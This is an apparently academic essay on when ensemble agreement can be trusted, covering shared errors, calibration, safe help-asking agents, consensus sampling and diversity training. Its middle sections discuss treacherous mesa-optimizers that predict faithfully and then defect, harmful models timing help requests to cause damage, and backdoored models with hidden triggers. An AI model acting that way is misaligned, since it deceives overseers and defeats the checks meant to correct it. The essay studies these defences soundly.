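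$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{unanimous})=\frac{c+(1-c)\,e^J}{c+(1-c)\bigl[e^J+(1-e)^J\bigr]}$$

If all members of an ensemble are wrong together on 1% of yes-or-no questions, and each errs independently on 20% of the rest, a unanimous answer from five members has a 3.1% chance of being wrong. Assuming that all errors are independent would give 0.1%. With 20 members the chance is 47%, while the assumption of independence would give about one in a trillion.

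The figure rises because adding members makes unanimous right answers rarer but leaves the number of common failures unchanged. Out of 10,000 questions, 100 cause a common failure. Five members are also unanimously right on 3,244 questions and unanimously wrong by coincidence on 3, so 103 of their 3,347 unanimous answers are wrong. Twenty members still fail together on 100 questions, but they are unanimously right on only 114, because 20 members that each err a fifth of the time are rarely all right. As a result, 100 of their 214 unanimous answers are wrong.

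The larger panel is still better overall, and only its unanimous answers are less trustworthy. A five-member panel's majority vote is wrong on 6.7% of all questions, while a 20-member panel's is wrong on about 1.2% if a coin toss decides ties.

Real questions differ in difficulty, and easy ones produce unanimity for a good reason. Suppose that all the members get 80% of the questions right, fail together on 1%, and err independently with probability 0.2 on the remaining 19%. As the panel grows, unanimity on that 19% becomes negligible, and the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong approaches

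$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.80}\approx 1.2\%$$

| Members | Wrong if unanimous, independent errors only | With 1% common failures | With 1% common failures and 80% easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.8% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| 20 | below 0.0001% | 47% | 1.2% |
| 50 | below 0.0001% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

With easy questions, adding members does almost no harm, but it also helps very little after the first four. The limit on how much agreement can raise confidence depends only on the ratio of common failures to easy questions. This may be why the unanimous answers of the four-model panel in *LLMs as a Jury* were far more reliable on MATH-500 than on GPQA, where the questions are harder. Asking one model many times has a similar limit. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* points out that the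 vote settles on that model's most common answer, even if it is wrong.

### Evidence that is too good to be true

The same effect occurs outside machine learning. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine a Roman pot found in Britain that is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A test for a trace element in British clay gives the right answer 70% of the time. But in 1% of pots, half of them British, the manufacturer added the element, and the test is then positive 90% of the time wherever the pot was made.

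The probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five positive results in a row. It falls to 90% after ten and 62% after twenty, because a longer run of positives makes it more likely that the element came from contamination. If no pots were contaminated, the probability after ten positives would be 99.98%.

In this case the probability falls towards 50%, because a positive result from a contaminated pot gives no information about the pot's origin. If 80% of contaminated pots were British, the probability would move towards 80% instead. If the test still worked slightly better than chance on contaminated pots, the probability would fall at first and then rise towards certainty as the results accumulated. Adding members to an ensemble can therefore overcome a shared failure only if each member's output still carries some information about the truth.

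Gunn and colleagues then apply the model to police identity parades. In the experiment they use, 52% of witnesses picked out the perpetrator of a staged crime. When the perpetrator was absent, 80% still picked someone, so an innocent suspect in a line of six has a 13% chance of being chosen. They assume that half of all suspects are guilty and that, in a biased parade, a witness chooses the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

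If 1% of identity parades are biased, the probability of guilt peaks at 94% after three unanimous witnesses. If only one parade in 10,000 is biased, it peaks at 99.7% after five, but ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three.

Ancient Jewish law required the Sanhedrin, a court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges, to acquit a defendant whom all the judges condemned. Gunn and colleagues model this by assuming that a judge condemns 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones in a fair trial, and 95% of all defendants, guilty or innocent, in a biased one. If half of the defendants are guilty and 1% of trials are biased, the probability of guilt falls from over 99.9% when 18 judges condemn to 79% when 22 do and 59% when all 23 do. These figures are only illustrative, because real judges discuss the case and the 95% is arbitrary.

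This doesn't mean that an ensemble's users should always welcome a dissenting vote. The table shows how often the majority of the 20-member panel is wrong if, in a common failure, each member is wrong with probability 0.95 instead of always.

| Questions | All 20 agree | 19 agree, 1 dissents |
|---|---|---|
| No easy questions | 24% | 6% |
| 80% easy questions | 0.4% | 26% |

A dissenting vote is reassuring when none of the questions are easy, because it makes a shared failure less likely. But if many of the questions are easy, dissent is a warning, because it shows that this question is not one of the easy ones. You can't tell from the votes alone which case applies.

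Repetition also can't always lower the error rate below a certain minimum. Cryptographic programs often check whether a number is prime with the Rabin–Miller test, which wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time. After 64 independent rounds, the chance of this error should be at most $2^{-128}$. But Gunn and colleagues estimate a $2.6\times10^{-13}$ chance that, over a month, a memory error changes the program so that it accepts every number. All the rounds would then agree, and this possibility makes the overall risk more than $2^{80}$ times the intended one.

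### When disagreement equals error

So far, the error rate among unanimous answers has depended on quantities that can't be calculated from the votes. For image classifiers, though, disagreement sometimes predicts the average error rate well. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same images with different random seeds, then measured how often they disagreed on new images. The disagreement rate of two networks with the same error rate could be anywhere from zero to twice that error rate, but in practice it was close to the error rate.

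Networks that trained on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and differed only in their starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. When each network trained on different images, the figures were 34.1% and 35.4%.

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Let $\tilde h_k(x)$ be the share of all possible training runs whose networks choose class $k$ for image $x$. The ensemble is calibrated if, among the images where this share is $q$, class $k$ is correct for a share $q$:

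$$P\bigl(Y=k \mid \tilde h_k(X)=q\bigr)=q$$

They prove that if this holds for every class and every $q$, the expected disagreement between two networks equals their expected error. The proof is short when there are only two classes, "yes" and "no":

1. Take the images for which a share $q$ of the networks answers "yes".
2. Two randomly chosen networks disagree if one answers "yes" and the other "no", which has probability $2q(1-q)$.
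3. By calibration, "yes" is correct for a share $q$ of these images, and a random network gets those wrong with probability $1-q$.
4. "No" is correct for the remaining $1-q$, and a random network gets those wrong with probability $q$.
5. The expected error is therefore $q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)$, the same as the disagreement.

If 80% of the networks answer "yes", both quantities are 32%. Averaging over all values of $q$ gives the full result. In effect, calibration makes the true label behave like one more network's vote, much as river forecasters assume the truth behaves like one more ensemble member.

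That assumption excludes errors that all the networks share, which matter most here. When $q=1$, the definition requires every unanimous answer of a calibrated ensemble to be right, so a shared error breaks the calibration that the theorem depends on.

The two averages can still match by accident. Suppose that on 75% of images, 80% of the networks are right and 20% give the same wrong answer. On another 16% of images all the networks are right, and on the other 9% all are wrong. The expected disagreement is 0.75 × 0.32 = 24%, and the expected error is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.09 = 24%. The two are equal, but 36% of the unanimous answers are wrong. Earlier work that Jiang and colleagues cite found a similar balance in real networks. Many images had more disagreement than error, many had less, and the differences cancelled in the average.

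Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. They show that the expected disagreement is the error rate predicted by treating the networks' vote shares as true probabilities. That prediction is correct if the vote shares are calibrated, but checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after reading a draft of the criticism.

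An ensemble that is well calibrated on familiar data may be less so on new data, so checking its calibration there requires labels. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the CIFAR-10 test images and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same classes from another source. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10, and on both test sets it worsened as the researchers included images on which the networks disagreed more.

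Still, the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, and Kirsch and Gal say the calibration measures do not explain this. Jiang and colleagues also further trained pretrained networks on one style of picture and tested them on others. The equality held approximately for most combinations, but it failed for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and for those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

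Chen and colleagues found that squared bias and variance were nearly equal on single images, but only when the networks were large and the image was correctly classified. On misclassified images, squared bias was larger than variance, so disagreement understated the shared part of the error.

### Unanimous errors at an unfamiliar speed

Experiments on machine bearings show how changed conditions can affect unanimous answers. In *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to recognize a normal bearing or one of three faults from short stretches of vibration data. Two classifiers combined many decision trees, and the third was a logistic regression. All three used the same twelve statistics of the signal.

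On one dataset, the three classifiers were tested at a motor load that was absent from the training data. All three were right on all 949 test samples, so they were right every time they agreed. On another dataset, the classifiers were trained at 600 and 800 revolutions per minute and tested at 1,000. The ensemble, which averaged their predicted probabilities, was right on only 40.6% of the 5,859 samples, while always answering "normal" would have been right on 50.0%.

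| Classifiers that agreed with the ensemble's answer | Samples | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,655 | 28.7% |
| Two | 3,203 | 72.9% |
| One | 976 | 66.9% |
| None | 25 | 64.0% |

Agreement was informative, since unanimous answers were wrong less than half as often as the others. But someone who used the ensemble only when all three classifiers agreed would still have accepted about 475 wrong diagnoses. Also requiring a confident average prediction would hardly have helped, because unanimous answers were wrong 28.2% of the time even in the half of the samples with the lowest entropy.

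At the new speed, the three classifiers were individually right on 30%, 41% and 58% of the samples. By a rough calculation, if their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, all three would have been right on 7.1% of the samples and would have given the same wrong answer on 1.9%. The actual figures were 20.1% and 8.1%. Both kinds of agreement were therefore more common than independence would imply, as in the calculation with easy questions and common failures. But that calculation assumed one shared error for every 80 shared successes, and here there was one for about every 2.5.

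The percentages may not carry over to other machines, because the samples overlap and come from only four recordings. The speed withheld from training was also the most favourable of the three available. When Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues withheld 600 revolutions per minute instead, the ensemble's accuracy was 24.7%, and when they withheld 800 it was 27.1%.

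## What must hold for an agent that asks for help when its models disagree to be safe?

The bearing classifiers sometimes agreed on a wrong diagnosis, so a rule to call an engineer whenever they disagreed would have missed those errors. Researchers have proved that certain agents that ask for help are safe, but the proofs rely on realizability, the assumption that the agent's set of models contains the true one from the start.

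### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define a reinforcement learner with a posterior over world-models. It also has a mentor, a person or a trusted policy, who can choose an action on its behalf. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds β, for example 0.95.
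2. It values each policy by the lowest return that any of the kept models predicts, and picks the policy with the highest such value. Call this value $Y$.
3. It draws one world-model at random from its posterior, and one model of the mentor from a separate posterior. It calculates the return $X$ that this mentor would earn in this world.
4. It draws a positive random number $Z$, for example between 0 and 2.

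The agent defers to the mentor if

$$X>Y+Z\quad\text{or}\quad Y=0$$

and otherwise follows the policy from step 2. With $X=0.9$, $Y=0.5$ and $Z$ spread evenly between 0 and 2, it asks 20% of the time. The rule does not measure disagreement directly. Disagreement matters because a single gloomy model among those kept is enough to lower $Y$.

The main safety result concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the robot driving into a stairwell. The designers don't need to describe $E$ in advance. Over the agent's whole life, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

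$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world-model $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ is the prior weight of an alarmist version of $\mu$ divided by $w(\mu)$. The alarmist version makes the same predictions as $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

Until $E$ happens, the two models make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$. If the alarmist model has more than $1-\beta$ of the posterior weight, the agent keeps it, because the discarded models together have less than that. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another action, or defers to the mentor if every action has a worst-case value of zero.

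This fails only if the alarmist model loses too much weight, which happens only if $\mu$ also loses too much weight. The proof needs realizability here, because when $\mu$ generates the data, the chance that its weight ever falls to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. Setting $c=c_E\,w(\mu)/(1-\beta)$ gives the theorem. If $\mu$ starts with 1% of the weight and the alarmist model with a thousandth of that, keeping the risk below 1% requires $\beta = 0.9999999$.

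The set must also contain an alarmist model for every event of concern, real rewards must stay above some positive minimum, and the mentor must itself avoid $E$. If the set of mentor models also contains the mentor's real policy, the agent's expected return is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of asking tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal, because nobody can compute it for a rich set of models.

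### An imitator that asks when plausible models differ

The agent in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) doesn't use rewards. It imitates a demonstrator, whose choices may be partly random. It treats a model of the demonstrator as plausible if the model's posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The agent takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any plausible model gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator to act. If one plausible model gives a left turn a probability of 0.7 and a right turn 0.3, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the agent turns left 40% of the time, turns right 30% of the time and asks 30% of the time.

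In a toy example, the imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients and had about half a million possible models of the demonstrator. No client quit in any of the 20 runs of 32,768 steps each. The imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or on about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps when a client wanted a recommendation.

If the true model is among the plausible ones, the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to an action cannot exceed the true probability. Including the steps on which the demonstrator acts, each action is then at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator always acted, where $\theta$ is the probability of asking. These factors multiply across steps, so with $\theta$ at 5% for 100 steps, a harmful sequence of actions could be up to 131 times as likely. Safety therefore also requires $\theta$ to shrink. Cohen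 and colleagues prove that the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all time is finite, and that events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, though the second bound is loose.

Both parts of the argument need realizability, meaning that the true model is among those the agent considers. The true model stays plausible forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. The bound on the sum of $\theta^3$ also contains $1/w$. If the true model is missing, $w$ is zero and neither result guarantees anything.

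*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021) applies the result to mesa-optimizers, learned models that pursue goals of their own. Such a model could predict the demonstrator perfectly for years, then make one false prediction when it would do the most damage. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 that the demonstrator would delete a company's files, and the true model gives 0. The imitator uses the lower number and does not delete them. As long as the true model is plausible, a harmful model can make the imitator ask for help, but cannot make it take an action that the demonstrator would never take.

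This kind of imitator might also help restrain a more ambitious agent. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that the usual penalty for diverging from a reference policy can be too weak when that policy is an ordinary Bayesian prediction of what people would do. In an unprecedented situation, the prediction gives some probability to many things that people would never do. If a model with a millionth of the weight predicts a harmful plan, following that plan adds at most ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats to the penalty, however long the plan lasts. An imitator that takes the lowest probability from its models would instead give the plan zero probability whenever the true model does, making the penalty infinite. Nobody has tested this remedy, because the imitator is intractable.

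### When the true model is missing

If the true model is among those the pessimistic agent keeps, a policy's worst-case value cannot exceed its real value, but otherwise it can.

Suppose the warehouse robot approaches a shelf at 4 m/s and can start braking 3 m or 6 m from it. Braking late is worth 0.9, and braking early is worth 0.8 because it wastes time. A collision is worth 0. The robot has often braked late on dry floors without trouble, but now the floor is wet.

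| Models kept | Worst case, late braking | Worst case, early braking | Choice | Result on the wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five dry-floor models | 0.9 | 0.8 | Late | Hits the shelf at 2.7 m/s |
| The same five and a wet-floor model | 0 | 0.8 | Early | Stops 0.56 m short |

With only the dry-floor models, late braking looks safe even in the worst case. Raising β makes no difference, because the robot already keeps all five models. The robot doesn't ask for help either. If the mentor always brakes early, which looks like a waste of time under these models, $X$ is 0.8 and $Y$ is 0.9, so $X$ can never exceed $Y+Z$.

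Some protection can remain even if the set lacks the true model. In a finite set where every model has an alarmist version, at least one alarmist version always keeps a certain minimum weight. With β close enough to 1, the agent will still avoid any unprecedented event that a program can recognize from the history and the next action. This protection doesn't cover late braking on a wet floor, because late braking at 4 m/s has happened before and the robot's records don't distinguish a wet floor from a dry one.

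The imitator can go wrong more permanently. Suppose the demonstrator turns left or right with equal probability, and the imitator's only two models give a left turn probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. While both models are plausible, the imitator asks 60% of the time. With α at $10^{-14}$, as in the restaurant example, one model stops being plausible once the demonstrator has made 24 more turns in one direction than in the other, which takes 576 requests on average. The remaining model's probabilities add up to 1, so the imitator stops asking. Since it learns only from the demonstrator's actions, its posterior never changes again, and it turns in one direction 80% of the time forever. If the set had also contained the correct model, with a third of the prior weight, the chance of that model ever becoming implausible would have been at most $3\times10^{-14}$.

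*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian updating. It proves that, in the worst case, an agent must either ask its mentor constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if an action that the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The mentor's choice must also depend only on inputs that the agent receives. This assumption fails, for example, if a robot's only input is its speed but its mentor brakes earlier when the floor looks wet.

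### Is an approximately correct model enough?

Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is often infeasible, because a computational model will never match a real demonstrator exactly. They think the imitator will plausibly still be safe if the best approximation in the set rarely causes harm. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, objects that a harmless model would have to stay among the top models the whole time. In a complicated world, no realistic model predicts everything correctly, so a harmful model will sometimes predict better by luck.

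Cohen replied that one of the realistic harmless models will be the best, and that the argument can be about that model. Demski answered that there need not be a unique best model, because the models' ranking can keep changing forever if the truth isn't in the set. Suppose a harmless model of Sally includes her opinions about flowers, and a harmful one includes her opinions about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important to her, the harmless model may drop out. The remaining models could then all be harmful and make the same false prediction. Cohen thought that there should also be a harmless model that includes her opinions about butter. Over a finite lifetime, α could also be low enough to keep the eventual best model in the set throughout.

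The example of left and right turns supports Demski. Any fixed α eventually excludes one of the two models, and in this imitator the excluded model cannot return. A short lifetime helps, as Cohen suggested, because over 100 requests the chance of excluding either model is about 3%. But the designers would have to choose α without knowing how far the harmless model will fall behind, and each halving of α multiplies the proven limit on the sum of $\theta^3$ by eight.

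Cohen's argument about harmless counterparts is better than it may look. Two models that have made the same predictions keep their prior odds, even if both are false, so a harmless counterpart would stay in the set as long as its prior weight was not too much smaller than the treacherous model's. But in the discussion of Cohen's post, Paul Christiano suggested, without proof, that the intended model might take 100 more bits to describe than an effective treacherous one. If each extra bit halves the prior weight, the treacherous model starts with about $10^{30}$ times as much weight, and an α of $10^{-14}$ excludes the intended model at once. Cohen guessed, also without proof, that the intended model is shorter, because a treacherous one must compute both the truth and when to depart from it.

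Even if Cohen is right about this, a harmless model can still be mistaken. For example, none of the robot's dry-floor models pursues a goal of its own, but all of them are wrong about the wet floor.

Demski also doubts that repeated training runs would supply the variety the method needs. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing a safe model, 44 runs would give a 99% chance of at least one. But if 10% is the chance that the training method works at all, either all 44 models are safe or none are, and the chance of getting a safe one stays at 10%. Demski thinks almost all of our uncertainty is shared across runs in this way.

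Demski's most serious objection is that a harmful model can control when the system asks for help, even if the true model is in the set. For example, it could trigger a request just as a self-driving car has to swerve. Cohen replied that a model can do this only by making a wrong prediction, which removes it from the posterior, so it can't communicate much this way. This limits how often one model can interfere, but in a car a single badly timed request might be enough to cause harm.

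### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace the assumption of a true model with one about how many models are safe. Their algorithm takes $k$ generative models and a number $s$ of them that the user believes to be safe, without knowing which. In each round it draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

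$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities that the models give this output}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

If it accepts nothing in $R$ rounds, it abstains. With three models and $s=2$, an output to which the models give probabilities of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 has a 90% chance of acceptance. If one model gives an output a probability of 0.5 and the other two each give 0.001, the chance is 0.6%.

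Whichever outputs count as unsafe, the probability of returning one is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, so the method doesn't require a definition of safety. If those models produce an unsafe output once in a million times on average, the risk with ten rounds ($R = 10$) is at most one in 100,000, whatever the other models do. An attacker would have to tamper with more than $k-s$ models to plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks, because a prompt that defeats one current model's safeguards often defeats others' too.

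The algorithm can meet this limit by always abstaining, so a useful system also needs most of its models to be safe and the safe models to give substantial probability to the same outputs. If two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$, which is 35% for 10 rounds and 0.5% for 50. But the limit on risk is five times higher with 50 rounds than with 10. Language models' distributions may also overlap very little on long answers, even when all the models are harmless.

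Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on images in which one of three sources had hidden a credit card number. Across 30 prompts, it never returned such an image, whereas choosing a source at random would do so a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round and on none with four. The test favoured the algorithm because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

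*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. If every round fails, it returns one of the rejected outputs, favouring those that the most confident models rate as highly probable. Its safety bound still assumes that a majority of the models are safe and that the chance of reaching this last step is negligible. That chance is large when the safe models' output distributions barely overlap. A malicious model that gives its own output a probability of 1 could then have that output returned, whereas the original algorithm would probably have abstained.

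Neither version protects against a fault that all the models share, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this for theirs. Agreement on the fault can make the result worse than using one model. Suppose three models each give a probability of 0.3 to the same insecure program and divide the remaining 0.7 among secure programs that the other two models would never write. One model alone produces the insecure program 30% of the time. With $s=2$, consensus sampling rejects every secure program, because two models give it zero probability, and accepts the insecure one whenever it is sampled. Over ten rounds, it has a 97% chance of returning the insecure program and a 3% chance of abstaining.

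## What can expose an error that every model shares?

Consensus sampling returned the insecure program because all three models proposed it, and nothing in their outputs marked it as insecure. There are two ways to expose such an error. One is to add models that don't make it, so that the models disagree. The other is to compare the models' predictions with an anchor, which is evidence about the truth that does not come from the models, such as a measured outcome.

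### Varying what the members share

Members can make the same error because they share data, an architecture or a pretrained network, so changing one of these may make their predictions differ. Suppose the warehouse engineers add a sixth model of stopping distance, trained on data from a second warehouse where the floor is always wet. Like the others, it takes only speed as input, and at 4 m/s it predicts 5.44 m. The standard deviation of the six predictions is 1.27 m, which is above the alarm's threshold of 0.3 m, so the alarm goes off on the wet floor.

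The alarm also goes off on the dry floor, because the sixth model predicts 5.44 m there as well. Adding the sixth model shows that the first five all assume a dry floor, but it doesn't show when that assumption is wrong. To show this, the sixth model would need a moisture sensor and braking runs on both kinds of floor. It would then predict 2.04 m on the dry floor and 5.44 m on the wet one, so the alarm would go off only on the wet floor.

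Other changes might not have exposed the error. Five new architectures trained on the same dry-floor runs would probably still predict about 2 m. If members still agree after a change, their agreement is evidence only against errors caused by what changed. For example, ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds selected better summaries, but policies trained against them still learned to overuse lists.

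### Choosing members whose errors differ

Developers who can choose among existing models could pick those whose errors overlap least. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, start with the most accurate language model and add others one at a time. At each step they add the model $j$ whose answer $X_j$ gives the most information about the correct answer $Y$, beyond what the answers $X_S$ of the models already chosen give:

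$$I(Y;X_j\mid X_S)$$

The test used 8,366 yes-or-no statements made from medical exam questions and 12 candidate models. An ensemble of five models chosen by the method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models, at least four of which came from OpenAI. In one run, the method chose two OpenAI models and one each from the Qwen, Kimi and Gemini families. Penalizing all similarity worked less well because it brought in weak models early, including one that was right only 67% of the time.

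Turkmen and colleagues represent each model's error as a hidden score that falls below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all the models, as when a question is hard for all of them. The correlation between two models' scores was about 0.7–0.8 within a family and 0.4–0.5 between families. If every model has error rate $\epsilon$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, then even the best way of combining infinitely many models leaves an error rate of

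$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)}{\sqrt\rho}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With individual error rates of 20%, this floor is 17.3% at a correlation of 0.8 and 9.2% at 0.4. Less correlated members nearly halve it but cannot remove it.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit in forecasts of real events. The researchers formed teams by dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model. They scored all 101 possible teams on 113 questions with known outcomes, where always answering 50% scores 0 points and perfect foresight scores 100. Grok 4 had only the third-best score on its own, but excluding it lowered the best team's score by 1.7 points, more than excluding any other model did. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, whose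 forecasts were much alike, lowered it by less than 0.1 points. The differences are small, and the researchers picked the best team on the same questions they used to score it.

Both selections relied on known answers, which must be available before members can be chosen by how their errors overlap. Diversity can also reduce accuracy. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) examined nearly 600 ensembles of neural networks and found that encouraging diversity often harmed ensembles of large networks. In a comparison of over 1,000 ensembles, using larger networks helped far more than mixing architectures, even though larger networks often disagreed less. When the goal is to detect shared errors, though, a weak member may still help by being right where the others are wrong, even if it lowers the ensemble's average accuracy.

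### Training members to disagree

Two methods from 2022 create the differences during training. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn use the example of photographs that show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can label all of them correctly by looking at the animal or by looking at the background. Their method, DivDis, tries to learn both rules, using unlabelled photographs from the setting where the classifier will work. It trains several heads $f_i$ on one shared network to minimize

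$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D\bigl(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\bigr)$$

The first term is each head's error on the labelled photographs. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predicted labels $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ on the unlabelled ones. The third keeps each head's overall mix of labels close to an expected mix $p(y)$, so that no head predicts "cow" for every unlabelled photograph. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of the last two terms.

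Rewarding heads for giving opposite answers would not be enough, because one head can contradict another on every photograph by using the same feature and reversing the label. If two heads each label half of the photographs "cow", the mutual information between their predictions is 0.693 nats whether they always agree or always contradict each other. It is zero if their predictions are independent.

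DivDis then obtains the true labels of the photographs on which the heads differ most, and keeps the most accurate head. In the example, one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would be enough to choose between the heads. In experiments where a misleading cue matched every training label, DivDis with 4 such labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another, a method they call D-BAT. The first network learns in the usual way. For two classes, 0 and 1, the second minimizes its own error on the labelled data plus a multiple of

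$$A=-\ln\bigl[p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\bigr]$$

averaged over unlabelled inputs, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' probabilities. If both networks give class 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the penalty is 0.20.

One test of D-BAT used images of handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training images and a random colour in the test images. An ordinary network learned the colours and was right on 12.3% of the test images, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The better of two D-BAT networks was right on 90.2%.

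The robot that estimates its speed from a wheel sensor and a camera shows how such training works. The members of its ensemble all gave the two readings about equal weight, so they estimated 2 m/s during a skid at 4 m/s. If the engineers reward disagreement on unlabelled recordings of skids and allow no negative weights, one member will rely on the wheel sensor alone and estimate 0 m/s, and another on the camera alone and estimate 4 m/s. One measured speed from the skid then shows which member is right. But if the unlabelled recordings contain no skids, the two readings are equal there, as they are in the training data, so no weights that fit the training data will make the members disagree.

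### What the unlabelled inputs must contain

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found the same limit in both methods. If the misleading cue gives the right label for every unlabelled input, accuracy on new data is no better than chance.

The methods also work best with different unlabelled data. D-BAT trains its second network to contradict the first on every unlabelled input, which works best if the cue is wrong about all of them. If the cue is right about half, a network that contradicts it everywhere is wrong about that half. DivDis trains for independent predictions and works best when the cue is right about half of the inputs. When the data departed from these ideal mixtures, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. A developer without labels may not know how often the cue is right.

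Using the second-best architecture or pretraining method instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two ensemble members made no meaningful difference. For example, with one D-BAT network on a bird-recognition task, accuracy on the hardest group of images was 57.1% for every ensemble size from two to five.

Benoit and colleagues also prove that many members can disagree widely even if none is right more often than chance. For example, if two floors are both wet, three members could call them "wet, dry", "dry, wet" and "dry, dry". Any two of these members disagree about at least one floor, but none is right about both. For $N$ inputs, there can be $2N-1$ members that all disagree with one another in this way and are each right about no more than half of the inputs.

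The unlabelled data can also introduce a new shortcut, as Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose all the unlabelled photographs have a black border. The second network can then follow the first network's rule on photographs without a border and reverse it on photographs with one. The two networks disagree as required, but both still classify photographs by the grass.

A shortcut can make ensemble members disagree even when training doesn't reward disagreement. In Wimmer and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, the members disagreed on most of the unfamiliar zeros. Training with a colour cue in every image also lowered accuracy on uncoloured digits from the classes they had learned, from 97% after training without colour to 41%.

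When the cue was a single coloured pixel, the members later agreed again, but they had not fully learned the shapes. Their accuracy on ordinary digits was still only 68%, with a standard error of 11 points. Wimmer and colleagues also point out that some members are more likely to converge on the same prediction in a larger ensemble. With five members and three classes, at least two members must choose the same class.

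### Disagreement where there should be none

A batch of unlabelled inputs usually contains familiar ones, and rewarding models for disagreeing about them causes false alarms. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) describes a hospital that collects a batch of X-rays each week, some of which may show a new disease. The method makes several copies of the hospital's diagnostic network. Each copy trains further on the old labelled X-rays and on the whole new batch, with every image in the batch given the same arbitrary diagnosis. Each copy is given a different diagnosis for the batch, so the copies learn to disagree about the new disease.

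If this training goes on too long, the networks also learn to disagree about familiar diseases. They learn this late because a familiar X-ray with a wrong diagnosis conflicts with similar, correctly labelled ones. Țifrea and colleagues therefore stop training when accuracy on separate labelled images starts to fall. They prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a simple network and data that form clear clusters.

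The test used CIFAR-10 photographs, with five classes treated as familiar and the other five as new. The method rated a new photograph as more suspicious than a familiar one 89% of the time, compared with 80% for an ordinary ensemble. It needs examples of the new class in the batch, so it is better suited to detecting an outbreak than a single unusual patient.

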